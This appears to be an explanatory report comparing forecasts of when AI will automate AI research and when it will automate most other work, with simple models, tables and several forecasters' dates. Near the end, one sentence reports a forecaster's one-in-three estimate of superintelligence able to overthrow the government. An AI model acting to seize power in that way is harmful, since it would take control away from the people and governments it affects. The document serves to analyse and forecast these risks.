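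Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects a quantity to become infinite. By the date of the singularity, something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must have slowed the growth. The model can still be useful if it describes a large increase in capabilities before then.

The singularity is also partly a result of the type of equation. In the usual models, growth depends on a power of the current level, and any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. Ord gives a counterexample:

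dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Delays have a similar effect, because Ord proves that a singularity needs ever-shorter feedback cycles. Shortening the cycles is harder for chips than for software, since a factory takes years to build. The model could therefore be right that growth accelerates and still give a date for the singularity that is much too early.

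### Adding bottlenecks

The simulation's least realistic feature is that output grows towards infinity while people still do 95% of the work outside software research. This happens because the baseline uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, so enough AI labour on a few tasks can make up for slow progress on all the others. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower elasticity, and in their model the tasks with slow progress, or "weak links", keep growth modest for a long time.

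Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and add them in an extension. Each addition of AI labour then contributes less than the last, so the shares in the condition no longer measure AI labour's effect. Growth can still become explosive, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset these diminishing returns.

To see how fast that would have to be, suppose the elasticity is 0.5, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and AI and people start with equal amounts of labour per task. The table gives AI's weight outside software research, which is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more AI labour. This weight replaces the 5% in the condition.

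| AI labour | AI's weight if it still does 5% of tasks | Total in the condition | Share of tasks AI must do to keep its weight at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 5% | 1.34 | 5% |
| 10 times as much | 0.5% | 1.04 | 14% |
| 100 times as much | 0.05% | 1.004 | 34% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.005% | 1.0004 | 62% |

If AI continues to perform only 5% of tasks in other sectors, the contribution from outside software research almost disappears, and the outcome again depends on whether software returns are above or below 1. To keep the total at 1.34, AI's share of those tasks has to rise from 5% to 62% while AI labour grows a thousandfold.

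Recent trends would produce that growth in about three years. Each year, software efficiency has roughly tripled and the stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold, which together make AI labour grow tenfold. AI would then have to go from doing 5% of tasks to 14% in the first year. It would reach only 6.6% at the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for machines taking over work in private business since 1950, and only 8.8% at the computer industry's faster rate.

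AI may not follow the pattern of past machines, because it could learn many tasks at once. Chan and colleagues accept that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle overcome the bottlenecks, but say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

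## How much the split changes forecast dates

A small model shows how much it matters to date the two milestones separately:

date of broad automation = date of AI research automation + G ÷ (s × g) + D

G is the gap in capability between the first AI that can automate AI research and AI that can automate most other work, measured in powers of ten of effective compute. If other work needs a hundred times as much, G is 2. Effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year before AI research is automated, and automated research multiplies that rate by s. D is the deployment lag in years.

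The model is an illustration, but earlier figures suggest reasonable inputs. In Davidson's 2023 example, research tasks needed about a tenth as much compute as an equal share of other tasks, so G is 1. In METR's simplified model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, so g is about 1.1.

If G is 2 and g is 1, then without a speedup, AI becomes able to do most work two years after it automates AI research. A fivefold speedup shortens this gap to 0.4 years, or about five months. In both cases, the deployment lag is added to the gap.

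| Deployment lag | Interval with no speedup | Interval with a fivefold speedup | Interval if AI also shortens the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 years | 10 years | 8.4 years | 5.2 years |

Faster research shortens the interval by 1.6 years in both rows, because it affects only the middle term of the formula. That is 40% of the shorter interval and 16% of the longer one.

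The last column assumes that AI makes half of the lag pass five times as fast, for instance by helping firms reorganise, but can't shorten the rest, such as the time a legislature takes to change the law. With an eight-year lag, this saves another 3.2 years, twice as much as faster research does. If a forecaster expects a long lag, the forecast date therefore depends more on how far AI can shorten that lag than on how fast AI research will go.

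Even a very large speedup can save at most G ÷ g, which is two years here. A fiftyfold speedup would bring broad automation only about four months sooner than a fivefold one. If G were 6, the difference would be 13 months. Whether automated research makes AI progress very fast therefore has little effect on this date unless G is large, though it matters a great deal for what AI can do afterwards.

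Automated software research also speeds up only part of the growth in effective compute. In METR's settings, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold. If AI makes software progress five times as fast while the chip supply grows as before, effective compute grows 3.5 times as fast, so s is 3.5.

The saving could also be smaller because firms can prepare while AI improves. Suppose each year of waiting for more capable AI lets them complete half a year of the reorganisation they will need. A speedup that removes 1.6 years of waiting then leaves them with 0.8 years more reorganisation to do afterwards, so broad automation arrives only 0.8 years sooner.

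By contrast, an error in the date of AI research automation shifts the date of broad automation by the same amount. Changing the time-horizon setting can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If that change delayed the other research milestones equally, broad automation would also come 21 years later.

### When broad ability comes first

G is negative if AI can do most other work before it can do AI research. The speedup then drops out of the formula, because people are still doing the research when AI becomes able to do most other work. If G is −1 and g is 1, AI can do most other work a year before it can do AI research.

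Employers may still be slow to use it. Broad automation comes one year after AI research automation if the lag is two years, and seven years after if the lag is eight. It comes first only if the lag is shorter than a year. Someone could therefore agree with Erdil and Barnett that research requires rarer abilities than most jobs do, and still expect AI to take over AI research first.

In the first row of the table, a forecaster who sets a single threshold at AI research and treats its date as the date for everything is 2.4 years too early. One who sets it at broad ability, adds the lag, and extrapolates at the old pace is 1.6 years too late. With a long lag, the larger danger is that readers mistake the date AI becomes able to do the work for the date it actually does it, an error of eight years in the second row. If G is negative, a single date hides the possibility that many people lose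 their jobs while AI companies still depend on human researchers.

### Forecasts with one date

Older forecasts usually gave a single date, and changes to definitions or data have moved that date much further than the fivefold speedup does in the example. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation.

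An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for automating every task, yet it was 69 years later. This gap can't measure how much harder one milestone is than the other. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the researchers asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about the question.

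More recent surveys still give distant dates for broad ability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 about when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of past predictions.

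Models have produced earlier dates, and those have moved too. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 when he published it, but using newer data on computing power and algorithms moves its date roughly a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, with its median settings, gives 2034.

Extrapolating revenue comes closer to dating actual use, because customers pay for AI they are using. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight but note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

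### Forecasts with two dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for milestones on both sides of the split. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. By April 2026, his median was mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2028. In August, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too confident to him.

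In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo also checked the dates against the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that events were unfolding at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028.

The forecasts changed sharply after METR's measurement at Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which implies an Automated Coder by then. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

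Their simpler calculations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Three of these each extend one recent trend: research taste, reported productivity, or the share of Anthropic's work that AI does with little supervision. None allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

The November dates leave only months between the two milestones in many scenarios. In the illustrative model, a six-month gap requires a fourfold speedup if G is 2, or a twofold speedup if G is 1. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, so a short gap doesn't require an extreme acceleration if G is small.

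### Why the forecasters shorten their model's interval

Lifland thinks the AI Futures Project's model predicts dates that are too late for the later milestones because it leaves out hardware and economic automation. Both have longer lead times than software research, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

His adjustments in December 2025 mostly affected the slower scenarios. He raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of doing so within one year only from 26% to 30%. New chip factories have years to contribute if software research stalls, but no time if software research alone produces superintelligence in eight months. The shift he expects towards research that needs fewer experiments would speed up the fast scenarios too.

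Lifland puts the Automated Coder later than the model does because the model may contain mistakes and doesn't treat data as a separate bottleneck. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier. His two medians were therefore about three years closer together than the model's.

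Halstead makes a similar correction with a formula. For each simulation, he draws a maximum interval of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability, and moves top-expert-dominating AI earlier if the interval exceeds that maximum. A 12-year interval is equally likely to become two, five or ten years or stay at 12, for an average of 7.25 years. A one-year interval never changes. To allow for unknown steps that must happen in order, he also gives each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum interval.

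These corrections are guesses about effects the model doesn't calculate. They also don't explain most of the disagreement within the AI Futures Project, which attributes the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's takeoff forecasts mainly to their different expectations about how quickly AI's research taste will improve.

### Other forecasters

Cotra expects a longer interval because physical production comes last. In Planned Obsolescence, before METR's report, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. That puts parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031.

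She expects the resulting AI to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough machines for it to control. In the illustrative model, automated research would quickly make up for G, and D would account for most of the remaining wait. She told Lee that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, which leaves roughly five years for this stage.

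Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also gives two dates. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). His broader forecast is that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*).

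If the first milestone takes the full two years, that leaves about two more for the second. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which could explain the extra two years. He therefore considers it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. A worker who can't learn from experience is much less useful, however capable they are on the first day.

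Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

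If every such explosion led to full automation before 2040, Erdil's two numbers would imply a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 if no early explosion occurred (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). Someone who shared his view of the slow path but gave the explosion a 55% chance would have a median within the fast path, which could be a decade earlier. The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's medians therefore makes their disagreement about the evidence look larger than it is, and Patel says the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

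In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of AI that matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines, but thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. Greenblatt doubted the early date partly because METR's trend then implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR has since measured up to 27 hours on harder tasks, which weakens that reason but doesn't remove it.

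Greenblatt also separated what AI could do from how much computing power would be available to run it. AI of this kind could do the vast majority of remote office jobs, but there might only be enough chips for it to do a substantial fraction of them at once, perhaps more than a quarter. On this view, limited chip supply alone would delay broad automation, even if employers and regulators had no objections.

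Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects a long lag between automating AI research and automating most jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, he grants that AI's abilities are advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could therefore accept a date as early as Kokotajlo's for automating AI research without expecting most jobs to follow soon. However, he treats an acceleration driven by AI research as a possible exception to his framework.

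| Forecaster | AI research automation | Broad milestone | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity around 2030, supremacy around 2031 | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years | None |
| Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years, possibly months | Matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | None |
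| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Full automation, median 2040 | None |
| Greenblatt, late 2025 | No separate date | 6% for Nobel-level AI by early 2027 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | No separate date | Beats strong professionals in non-physical work, median 2047 or 2050 | It arrives this century |

Most of the broad milestones in the table are about what AI can do. The possible exception is Erdil's "full automation", which may mean that machines are actually doing the work. The split also can't explain why the dates in the first and last rows differ by about two decades, since both rows are about cognitive work and neither includes deployment. The panel answered before METR's report and considered *every* non-physical occupation instead of virtually all tasks, but most of the gap probably comes from disagreement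 about how fast AI will improve.

### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's supporting documents once implied that its forecast dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. Since August 2026, the dates have described what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecast date that assumes full-speed development can be much earlier than the date the forecaster actually expects. Suppose someone gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent that. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the milestone is now unlikely to arrive by then, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

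Some of the apparent disagreement could come from whether forecasts assume no slowdown in development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, without saying whether the figure allows for a slowdown. thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, explicitly assuming no slowdown.

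The full-speed condition applies to AI development and does not change D. A country could allow unlimited AI research and still require a human doctor to sign every prescription. Such rules would delay broad automation without changing either of the AI Futures Project's dates.

### What an observer would see first

If AI research is automated first, the early signs appear inside AI companies. Greenblatt worked backwards from Anthropic's prediction to show what it would require, compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. Redwood Research presents the result as a sketch of Anthropic's view, which Greenblatt did not hold himself.

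| Date in the sketch | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8-fold | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost threefold | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About fivefold | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | All or nearly all AI research |
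| March 2027 | Not given here | Nobel-level work in most disciplines |

Only a month separates the last two rows, because AI in the sketch soon needs much less data to learn other fields.

Progress matches some of the sketch but is far behind the rest. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is more than the sketch required in September, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate performance on a company's own engineering work, which would reduce METR's 27 hours to less than two working days, whereas the sketch called for months. The length of task that AI can complete alone is probably the better guide to full automation, because staff can report large gains while AI still depends on them.

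The share of code that AI writes is a poor sign of how close AI research is to being automated. Anthropic's staff reported speedups of only 20% to 40% in 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the company's committed code. Success on enormous software projects is also an ambiguous sign. In the sketch, AI rebuilds a large compiler from scratch shortly before it takes over research engineering. But in 2026, Redwood Research expected that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time on some projects that would take people years or decades, provided the projects were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expected AI to handle only tasks that would take people hours or days.

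Under this ordering, employment statistics might show little until after AI research is automated. Many occupations could then change within a few years, as Paleka predicts. Outsiders might notice the automation of research late, because a company can use its best models internally before selling them. Its employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had taken over their research, but checking this for other kinds of work would be slower and messier.

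If broad ability comes first and employers adopt it quickly, the public sees the change before AI companies do anything unusual. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett foresee waves of job losses, which would reach many industries and shift public opinion. AI would improve mainly because companies built more computing power, and their human researchers would still be essential. Office employment would fall and AI revenue would rise, but AI companies would not suddenly achieve more with a given supply of chips.

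| Ordering | First signs in AI companies | First signs in labour markets |
|---|---|---|
| AI research first, short lag | AI completes ever longer research tasks alone, and models improve faster than added chips can explain | Little change, then many occupations affected within a few years |
| AI research first, long lag | The same | Gradual change over a decade or more |
| Broad ability first, short lag | Revenue from ordinary work grows quickly while people still direct the research | Waves of job losses across industries |
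| Broad ability first, long lag | AI passes tests of ordinary jobs but remains a poor researcher | Little change at first |

Revenue is hard to interpret. In an interview, Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR reported, AI progress had doubled. Gains confined to AI research would produce that pattern, but so would slow adoption, lower prices, or shifting chips from customers to research.

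A quiet labour market is also compatible with three of the four rows, so employment figures alone can't show which ability came first. Testing the same model on research and on ordinary work would be more informative. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. G would be positive if AI could run an AI company's research by then but failed at unfamiliar games and routine office jobs, and negative if it learned the games and jobs easily but still wrote papers that reviewers rejected.
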